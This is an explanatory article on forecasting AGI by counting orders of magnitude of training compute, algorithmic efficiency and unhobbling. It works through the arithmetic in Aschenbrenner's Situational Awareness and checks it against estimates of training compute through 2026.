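# AGI forecasts that count orders of magnitude of compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling

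## What does it mean to count orders of magnitude of effective compute?

Counting orders of magnitude is a way of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. A forecaster estimates how fast several inputs to AI are growing, expresses the growth of each in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, adds these up, and asks what a system built with that much more input could do. People who forecast this way mostly want to know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Definitions vary, but AGI usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

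The best-known forecast of this kind is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner counts growth in training compute (the arithmetic used to make a model), gains in algorithmic efficiency (getting the same result with less arithmetic) and "unhobbling", a catch-all term for changes that make a finished model more useful. Compute and efficiency combine in a simple formula, but unhobbling doesn't fit it well.

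### How developers make a language model

The forecasts are mostly about large language models, which are neural networks that take in and produce text. Each network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the arithmetic. The parameters start out random. The training program feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

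Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. This makes it awkward to use, because it may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual steps. Developers train the model on examples of instructions carried out well, tune it towards answers that human or AI raters prefer, and apply reinforcement learning to problems in mathematics and programming, where a checking program can reward a correct answer. Engineers call running the trained model inference, and the computation used to respond to a request is called test-time compute, or inference compute.

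### Counting FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Here, FLOPs measure a total amount of arithmetic, not speed, although chip makers use FLOPS to mean operations per second.

There is a handy rule for the training total. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, accordingly put training compute at about six FLOP per parameter per token:

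C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. An imaginary model with 100 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ by the estimate that Situational Awareness uses.

If a developer has not published the size of a model, an outsider can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the run probably achieved. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) calculated the figure both ways for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and got unusually close results of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In general, OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of two or three, which is an error of up to half an OOM. That error is tolerable when the quantity has grown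 several hundred thousand times over, though it would be too large for most purposes.

The count conventionally covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, as well as all later use of the model.

### Why the axis is logarithmic

The reason for thinking in factors of ten at all comes from the scaling laws, regularities in how loss falls as training grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, if a developer splits compute sensibly between a bigger network and more data, the loss follows a power law:

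L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details of the set-up. Multiplying C by ten divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, a cut of roughly 11%. This holds from any starting point, so going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP cuts the loss by the same 11% as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴, although the second step takes a thousand times as much additional arithmetic.

On an ordinary graph this relation is a curve that drops steeply and then crawls, with all the smaller models squashed against the left edge. On logarithmic axes it becomes a straight line, since

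log L = 0.05 × (log C₀ − log C)

and each OOM of compute moves the model one equal step along that line. Hence the forecasters' habit of asking how many OOMs separate two models, where an accountant would ask how many FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the line over the range they tested, but they pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The loss also measures only how well a model predicts text, so an 11% fall does not show whether the model can now pass a law exam or debug a program. A forecaster must also relate loss to abilities, and that relationship is much less precise. Situational Awareness presents its extrapolation as rough and qualitative.

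### The formula

Developers can lower a model's loss by using more compute or by improving the training method. Suppose researchers find a method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. A lab can use it to cut its compute bill by 90%, or it can use the same amount of compute as before to get a model that would previously have needed ten times as much. The new method has a *compute multiplier* of 10.

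Effective compute puts both kinds of improvement on one scale:

E = C × A

C is the training compute in FLOP, and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some chosen reference date, so that A = 1 on that date. Taking logarithms to base ten turns the product into a sum:

log E = log C + log A

Suppose a laboratory trains its best model with 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference year. Some years later it uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times more, and its methods have become 10 times as efficient. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 100 × 10 = 1,000, or 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs. The new model's effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training used only 10²⁶, because the laboratory would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to build an equally good model with its old methods.

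Factors that are not powers of ten work the same way. Doubling is 0.3 OOMs, tripling is about 0.5, and a factor of 30 is about 1.5. Growth of half an OOM a year comes to 2 OOMs, or a factor of 100, after four years.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that between 2014 and 2023 the compute used to train language models grew about a million-fold, and that better pretraining methods were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase. Together they multiplied effective compute by about 22 billion, which is 6 + 4.3 = 10.3 OOMs. Compute accounts for a little under 60% of that total, a percentage that makes sense only on the logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add rather than multiply. The 22,000 figure is also somewhat doubtful, because it comes from applying an estimated rate of improvement over nine years. The paper notes that its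 data contain no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold.

That difficulty is typical. An engineer with access to the training run can count C, but A has to be inferred, and the result depends on how performance is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)*, a study of how regulators might use such measures, gives the example of four times the effective compute of GPT-4, as judged by loss on test text. A different test may give a different multiplier.

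### The curve that shifts to the left

People who work with effective compute usually picture it as a graph, which the research group Epoch AI draws in an introduction to the subject. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows performance. Models trained with the same set of methods lie on a rising line. A better algorithm produces a second line to the left of the first, because each level of performance now takes less compute.

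The horizontal distance between the lines is log A. If the new method needs a tenth of the compute, its line lies one OOM to the left. The vertical distance is how much a laboratory's model improves if it uses the new method with the same compute budget.

Researchers measure the shift roughly as the picture suggests. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum (2026)* compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The researchers train models at increasing compute budgets with each optimizer and join the standard optimizer's results into a curve. For each model trained with a new optimizer, they use the curve to find how much compute the standard one would have needed to reach the same loss. The multiplier is the ratio of that compute to the compute the new optimizer used. Where the standard optimizer's runs don't reach that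 loss, the researchers extend the last segment of its curve, so some of the multipliers depend on extrapolation.

If the lines are parallel, the gap between them is the same at every scale, and a single number, A, fully describes the improvement. But the lines need not be parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* replaces A with a function f(C), where the new method needs only C / f(C) compute to match the old method at compute C. If f grows with C, the improvement depends on scale, and the formula E = C × A holds only at the scale where A was measured.

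### Where the accounting came from

OpenAI took the first step toward this count in 2018. It identified algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress, but tracked only compute because the others were hard to measure. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, partly because chips had improved but mostly because developers were willing to pay for many more of them.

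Two years later, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated algorithmic progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained newer image classifiers and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had. For the six years up to 2018 the factor was 25. They multiplied it by the 300,000-fold growth in compute over those years to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, or about 6.9 OOMs. They called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper. They also thought 25 was probably too low, because comparing newer systems with AlexNet doesn't count the ideas that made AlexNet possible.

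Hernandez and Brown also split the growth in compute into hardware and spending, and with that the accounting had the form in which forecasters took it over:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Ajeya Cotra in 2020 and Tom Davidson in 2023 built long-range forecasts of advanced AI on products of this kind.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner added a term for unhobbling, which covers everything done to a model beyond better pretraining. For example, a model that has to answer 17 × 24 − 9 at once must commit to the first digit before it has worked anything out. If the same model can write down its steps, it can work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, add them to get 408, and subtract 9 to get 399. Each step is easy, and the model can read the earlier steps as it writes the next one. It now solves problems it used to get wrong, although its parameters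 have not changed. Situational Awareness would describe the model as hobbled until it was given room to reason. Unhobbling also includes chat tuning, tools such as a web browser, and scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it plan, retry and check its work.

Such a gain does not clearly fit in E = C × A. C does not change because the training run is over, and A does not change either if it measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given pretraining loss.

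Reasoning also uses compute when the model answers a question, not when it is trained. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model from earlier would use about 2 × 10¹² FLOP on a bare answer of ten tokens and 2 × 10¹⁴ on a thousand tokens of reasoning. That is 2 OOMs more test-time compute for every question. It would still take three billion of the long answers to use as much compute as the training run did.

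The size of the benefit also varies with the task. Writing out steps helps a lot with long arithmetic but hardly at all with recalling the capital of Peru. A technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement on a given task. This gives a separate figure for each task, but the formula requires a single multiplier for the whole model. Aschenbrenner concedes that these gains are hard to measure on the same scale as compute and algorithmic efficiency, and the chapter's main graph of effective compute leaves them out.

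## How did Situational Awareness count its way to AGI by 2027?

Aschenbrenner estimates how much effective compute grew between OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and how much more it should grow by the end of 2027. GPT-2 could just about string sentences together, while GPT-4 wrote working programs and outscored most high-school students on their exams. The two growth estimates are about equal, so he expects another improvement of about the same size and thinks it could well lead to AGI, by which he means a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.

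The figures are scattered through the chapter and its footnotes. Together they make this ledger:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs (best guess 2) |
| Effective compute (total) | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs (best guess about 5) |
| Unhobbling (not in the total) | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

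Aschenbrenner gets each total by adding the low ends of the ranges together and the high ends together. A total of 3 OOMs therefore means that compute and algorithms both grow at the low end of their ranges, and 6 means that both grow about as much as he thinks they might. Compute grows less in the forecast than it did in the past, and larger gains from algorithms make up some of the difference.

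### The compute entries

To measure past compute growth, Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which were about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was therefore 2,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.3 to 4 OOMs, though Aschenbrenner rounds the low end up to 3,000 in the chapter. This hardly matters, because Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which makes the growth 5,000-fold, or 3.7 OOMs.

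About half of this growth happened in a single year, between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Aschenbrenner treats that jump as a one-off, because GPT-2 was a small experiment that OpenAI could scale up a long way just by using an entire data centre. After GPT-3, each generation needed a new and much bigger cluster of chips. His forecast therefore uses the slower long-run trend, in which the compute behind leading models had grown by roughly 0.5 OOMs a year for about 15 years. Over four years that comes to 2 OOMs.

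If anything, 0.5 OOMs a year is a cautious estimate. Epoch AI recommended describing the trend up to May 2024 as growth of 4 to 5 times a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs. Four years at that pace would add 2.4 to 2.8 OOMs.

Aschenbrenner then asks whether anyone could build the machines. In Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter, he starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4. It had the power of about 10,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote), and he thinks it cost around $500 million and drew about 10 megawatts. He then adds an OOM every two years:

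| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100 equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 OOM | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 0.1 GW |
| 2026 | 2 OOMs | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 3 OOMs | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 4 OOMs | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The last of these clusters would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner cites press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster for 2028, and rumours of a one-gigawatt cluster in Kuwait, as evidence that companies were already moving this way. He concludes that 2 more OOMs of compute by the end of 2027 are very likely and that 3 are plausible.

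Aschenbrenner made the table of clusters by extending the trend, so it shows what the trend would cost but is not independent evidence for it. Epoch AI has since estimated that training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 onwards, although *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading cluster in 2030 will cost only $200 billion and need only 9 GW.

### The algorithm entries

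Leading labs don't publish their efficiency gains, so Aschenbrenner estimates this number from indirect evidence. The most systematic evidence comes from two statistical studies. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) collected results for image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They fitted a model that divides the gains in accuracy between more compute, more data and the passage of time, which stands in for better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. Ho and colleagues used a similar method for language models and found a halving time of about eight months.

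These rates come to about 0.4 and 0.45 OOMs a year, and Aschenbrenner rounds both to 0.5. Over four years, the rounding raises the gain from 40 or 64 times to 100 times, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the studies. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months for image classifiers and from 5 to 14 months for language models. Converted into OOMs over four years, the language-model interval is almost exactly 1 to 3. This matches Aschenbrenner's range for 2027, though he doesn't say he derived it this way.

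For the four years before GPT-4's release, Situational Awareness discounts the trend in algorithmic efficiency, which at 0.5 OOMs a year would give 2 OOMs. OpenAI described GPT-3 as little more than a bigger GPT-2, and it finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, months before releasing it. That leaves closer to two years of algorithmic progress than four, so the low end of the estimate is 1 OOM.

Some of the individual improvements are public. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a model named Chinchilla to show that developers had been making their networks too large and training them on too little text. Aschenbrenner says that correcting this cut the compute needed at GPT-3's scale by a factor of at least 3, and Ho and colleagues calculate a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their day. Aschenbrenner also cites a comparison in which a few small changes to the network and the training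 procedure cut compute by a factor of 6, at least in small models. If these gains are independent, they multiply to a factor of 18, or about 1.3 OOMs, which is within his range of 1 to 2.

Aschenbrenner's evidence from prices is weaker. OpenAI charged programmers $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 when it came out. For GPT-4 it charged $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output, so a far better model cost about the same. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so parameters grow by half as many OOMs as compute. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameters, so GPT-4 should have been a good deal more expensive to run than GPT-3 unless better algorithms cancelled the increase. He infers that algorithms supplied about half of the growth in effective compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Taken literally, this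 would be 1.5 to 2 OOMs, as much as compute supplied.

He calls this calculation very naive, and it is, because companies set prices for many reasons and a trick that makes a model cheaper to run may do nothing for the cost of training it. The same problems apply to another price figure in the chapter, a fall of nearly 3 OOMs in under two years in the cost of getting half the questions right on MATH, a test made of problems from high-school competitions. His notes give a 20-fold fall from Google's Minerva model to GPT-4 and a 30-fold fall from GPT-4 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which multiply to 600, or 2.8 OOMs. Aschenbrenner uses the figure to show that a lot of algorithmic progress is possible, and admits that it may not carry over to training.

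The best guess of 2 OOMs for 2027 assumes the trend continues for four years. The high end of 3 allows for a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Situational Awareness puts the gain from the transformer at very roughly 10 times. Ho and colleagues estimate about 7 times, with a wide interval.

### Four OOMs or five?

The trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency each add half an OOM a year, or 4 OOMs together over four years. That is a factor of 10,000, roughly a tenth of the chapter's headline figure of about 100,000.

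Aschenbrenner's best guess for the total is 5 OOMs, and his best guess for algorithms is 2. Compute would then have to grow by 3 OOMs, which he calls only plausible. If it grows by the 2 OOMs he calls very likely, the total is 4. His best guess for the total therefore combines a middling outcome for algorithms with the top of the range for compute, and he doesn't explain why.

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of start date. The "four years" after GPT-4 is approximate. From its release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is four years and nine months, and both trends together would add about 4.8 OOMs in that time. The table of clusters starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. From then to the end of 2027 is about five years and four months, which at 0.5 OOMs a year adds 2.7 OOMs of compute. Adding 2 for algorithms makes 4.7. Epoch AI's faster rate for compute would also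 bring the total close to 5, even over four years. So 5 is defensible, though multiplying the chapter's stated rates by its stated period doesn't produce it.

The missing OOM matters because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he measures at 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Growth of 5 OOMs would match that. Growth of 4 would fall short of even the lowest estimate, and growth of 3, which is within his forecast range, would fall well short.

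The chapter also expresses the forecast more vividly, as training time. If training GPT-4 took three months, a leading lab in 2027 will be able to train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, or 5.1 OOMs, so this restates the best guess in different units and adds no evidence. If the total were 4 OOMs, the training would take 13 minutes, and with 3 it would take more than two hours. Aschenbrenner notes that a lab couldn't compress one run that far, because only so much of the work can happen in parallel. He thinks it is more realistic to imagine the lab training 1,440 such models in a day.

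### Unhobbling is not in the total

The 3 to 6 OOMs in Situational Awareness, like its main graph, cover only "base" effective compute, and unhobbling comes on top. Some readers have wrongly included unhobbling in the total. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a long forum post, lists scaffolding, tool use and unhobbling among the sources of that growth. Aschenbrenner also kept the two separate in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the day the essays came out. He said that scaling alone would produce another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027 or 2028, and that unhobbling would then turn the resulting models into agents.

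The confusion is understandable, because early in the chapter Aschenbrenner proposes to measure all three kinds of progress in units of effective compute. He doesn't do this for unhobbling, but he still judges its gains to be at least roughly as large as those from compute or from algorithms. A reader who took this literally could add another 2 or 3 OOMs and get a total of 7 or 8. Aschenbrenner never adds them, and his table lists unhobbling as a change in the kind of product.

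Unhobbling often takes only a fraction of the compute used for pretraining, and Aschenbrenner believes it releases abilities the base model already has. His examples up to 2024 include chat tuning, written-out reasoning (chain of thought), tools, scaffolding and the later rounds of post-training that considerably improved GPT-4 after its release. They also include the growth in context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro.

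For several of these he quotes the increase in compute that would give the same gain, which ranges from about 5 times to over 100 times. He also cites results from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. On METR's set of agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time. Better post-training, tools and scaffolding raised this to nearly 40%. The base model was the same throughout, so none of the gain can have come from more pretraining.

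### From chatbot to agent

Aschenbrenner thought the models of 2024 were still badly hobbled. They had no long-term memory, couldn't operate a computer, and mostly answered without thinking first. They could hold short exchanges but couldn't work independently for a week to finish a project, and they knew almost nothing about the person or company they were working for.

He names three things that would turn such a chatbot into something like a colleague. One is onboarding. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any of the company's documents or met the team. A model with a long enough context could read the documents, message history and code before starting work.

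Another way to unhobble a model is to let it use far more test-time compute. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so this is equivalent to a few minutes of thought. At the same speed, a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens, and a few million tokens are several months of work. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is an increase of 4 OOMs in test-time compute. Based on results from the board game Hex, he suggests this might be worth 3 OOMs of pretraining compute.

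GPT-4 couldn't make use of so many tokens, because it got stuck and failed to correct its own errors. Aschenbrenner argues that pretraining didn't teach it how, because the internet contains almost no records of someone's complete train of thought over a month-long project. He thought it lacked only a few skills, mainly planning and noticing mistakes, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them. When Patel pressed him on how long this would take, he guessed between six months and three years.

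The last ingredient is computer use, which Aschenbrenner considered the most straightforward. Models that could handle images as well as text would learn to use a screen as people do, so they could join video calls, send messages and use ordinary software. He calls a system with all three abilities a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could take on much as it would a new employee.

Aschenbrenner adds that this might not need a base model much better than GPT-4. If so, the exact number of OOMs matters less than the headline implies, and a good part of the case for AGI by 2027 depends on unhobbling, the only one of the three components he doesn't quantify. He accepts that if unhobbling goes less far than he expects, the result will be expert chatbots rather than expert coworkers, even if the trends in compute and algorithms hold.

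### The data wall and the error bars

The chapter's longest caveat is about the data wall, the point at which developers run out of useful text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, holds over 100 trillion, but much of that is spam or duplicates, and Aschenbrenner cites a simple removal of duplicates that leaves 30 trillion. Public code amounts to a few trillion tokens. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but Aschenbrenner cites research that found a model gains almost nothing after about 16 repetitions.

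This soon becomes a problem under the Chinchilla rule, in which parameters and training text grow in equal proportion. The low end of Aschenbrenner's forecast is 100 times the compute, which would require 10 times the text. Ten times Llama 3's training data is 150 trillion tokens, more than his figure for the whole of Common Crawl, spam included.

The data wall, where labs run out of text to train on, threatens the assumption that each further OOM improves models by about as much as the last one did. Labs could still buy more chips, and the forecast number of OOMs could prove exactly right, without AGI arriving. Aschenbrenner says there is a "very real chance" of progress stalling in this way, in which case language models might matter about as much as the internet has.

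He nevertheless expects labs to get past it, partly because people inside them seemed confident. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that data would not be a blocker. Insiders know more about unpublished research, but they also have investors to reassure, so their confidence is not strong evidence.

His other reason is an analogy with how people study. In pretraining, a model skims a mathematics textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages, thinks them over, discusses them, and keeps trying the exercises after getting some wrong. Methods that let a model do something similar, such as practising on problems or learning from text that other models write, should extract more from the same material. He points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which began by imitating human games and became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. The analogy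 makes a solution plausible but doesn't show that one exists for language, where there is usually no clear win or loss. Aschenbrenner himself describes finding the equivalent of self-play for language models as a key research problem.

Aschenbrenner thinks models might improve faster than the old trend if labs got past the data wall, so the wall widens the error bars in both directions. It is also tied to unhobbling, because he proposes reinforcement learning on hard problems both as a way past the wall and as a way to teach models to use millions of tokens of reasoning. The two efforts could easily succeed or fail together, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than if the risks were independent.

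Aschenbrenner states the chapter's conclusion inconsistently. He opens by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", later writes that "we are on course" for it, and then warns that the error bars are large and that decade-long trends may break. He never gives a probability for the date.

### Uncertainty over OOMs

An addendum to the chapter makes a separate argument, which doesn't depend on 5 OOMs being enough. Aschenbrenner used to doubt that AGI would come soon. Nobody knew what it would take, so it seemed reasonable to spread the probability thinly over many decades rather than single out the present one. He now thinks people should spread it over OOMs of effective compute instead, because they are unsure how much AGI needs, and then estimate when the world will pass through each OOM.

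The chance of AGI arriving in a particular year then depends on two things:

chance in that year ≈ chance per OOM at the level reached × OOMs gained that year

Other things being equal, this method gives AGI the highest probability of arriving in the years when effective compute grows fastest. Aschenbrenner expects a little over 10 OOMs of growth in the 2020s, and his own figures add up to about 11. Compute grew by nearly 2 OOMs from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the table of clusters adds 4 more by 2030, and ten years of algorithmic progress at 0.5 OOMs a year add 5. By comparison, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade even in its best years.

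Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s because this decade's gains come from changes that can only happen once. Spending on a single cluster can rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions or a trillion, but after that it can't grow much faster than the economy, at about 2% a year. Chip makers have gained a lot by designing chips specifically for AI and using less precise arithmetic, and by then will have used up most of those gains. Most of the suitable researchers will already work on AI. He is least sure of this last point, since nobody knows how many algorithmic improvements remain. Later writers make similar arguments. *The case for AGI by 2030* holds that investment in compute and research can't keep growing at present rates much beyond that year, and *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would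 take until about 2050.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that at the start of 2024 AGI is equally likely to need any amount of further growth in effective compute between 0 and 20 OOMs, so each OOM carries a 5% chance. Effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year until the end of 2030 and by a quarter of an OOM a year after that. Each year through 2030 then has a 5% chance of bringing AGI, and each later year has a 1.25% chance. The seven years through 2030 have a combined 35% chance. Covering all 20 OOMs takes 59 years, and spreading the probability evenly over those years would give the first seven only 12%.

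The most likely year for AGI in this example falls in the 2020s, but the median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2042. Aschenbrenner claims only that the most likely year is late in this decade, and he accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median. This is a much weaker claim than a prediction of AGI by 2027, because someone could accept it and still think that AGI will probably not come this decade, and that if it doesn't, it may be a long way off.

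The argument can still fail if AGI is much more likely to need many more OOMs than only a few. In the example, growth is four times as fast before 2031 as after. The most likely year would therefore move into the slow period if some later OOM were more than four times as likely to be the decisive one as any OOM passed this decade. Someone who thinks AGI needs at least 15 more OOMs has no reason to favour the 2020s, however quickly the first 10 pass. Estimates of the number needed can differ widely. A commenter on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future*, a forum post about AI timelines, calculates that the post implies a median of five more jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or about 10 OOMs, and then suggests 4 OOMs as the most likely single value.

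## Has training compute grown as projected, and can it keep growing?

Training compute is the easiest to check of the three kinds of progress that Aschenbrenner counts. He assumes it grows by 0.5 OOMs a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and growth at that rate would bring the figure to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. Companies have built the hardware for a training run of that size about as fast as he expected. But only speculative estimates put any 2026 model near the trend, and some of the best models since GPT-4 used far less compute than the trend implies.

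### Models against the line

Most of the estimates in this table come from Epoch AI. The last column gives each model's distance from the line in OOMs.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Line on that date (FLOP) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | +0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (from test scores) | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | −0.5 |
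| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | −0.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | −0.8 |

Both models above the line came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 2.3 years later, so the compute used in the largest known training run grew by 0.6 OOMs a year. A month after Grok 4, OpenAI released GPT-5, which used about a tenth as much compute as Grok 4.

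GPT-5 was less unusual than it looks in the table. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The largest models were often not the best, so a trend fitted to the largest runs overstates how much compute the best models needed.

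In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. The projected trend line passed that level in December 2025, so by December 2026 the largest known run was a year, or half an OOM, behind. This gap could simply reflect secrecy, since Epoch AI has little data on the leading labs' models after early 2025.

Some estimates are higher. A comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The estimate rests on a guess that each company had 1 to 2 GW of computing hardware in late 2025 and used 300 MW of it for the run, enough to power about 200,000 H100s. Running those chips for three months at 40% of their peak speed gives roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is very close to the line. But this is a calculation of what the companies could have done,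 with no direct evidence that they did it. It also assumes 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is half as fast at the more precise 16-bit kind, which would cut the total by about half.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs. Starting from GPT-4, that rate would have produced a training run of about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, about 17 times the compute used for Grok 4. Even the speculative estimates fall well short of this. The fivefold rate describes the years since 2020 reasonably well, but no public evidence shows that it held in 2026.

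### How good are the estimates?

When Epoch AI knows too little about a model's hardware or size to calculate its training compute, it estimates the compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, or about 0.3 OOMs, and the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

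The method is also somewhat circular. A lab with unusually good algorithms gets higher scores from the same compute, so the method overestimates how much compute the lab used. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on test-time compute.

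Estimates from test scores can also be too low, and the one for GPT-4.5 probably is. In a breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the assumptions give 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is two to nine times the estimate from test scores, so GPT-4.5 may well have been on the projected trend line.

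Grok 4's position is uncertain for a different reason. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but this relies on xAI's often vague statements about how much it scaled up from Grok 3. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours would require running the chips at about 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is high, although some 8-bit arithmetic could explain it. At 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 would be almost exactly on the line.

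### Why did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

Before GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied training compute by about 100 with each whole-numbered GPT model. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed at least 10²⁷ FLOP, but OpenAI didn't have enough chips to spare. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports estimates by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who thinks OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run that size would have needed at least 200,000 chips and probably more, or about half of the company's supply, for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments.

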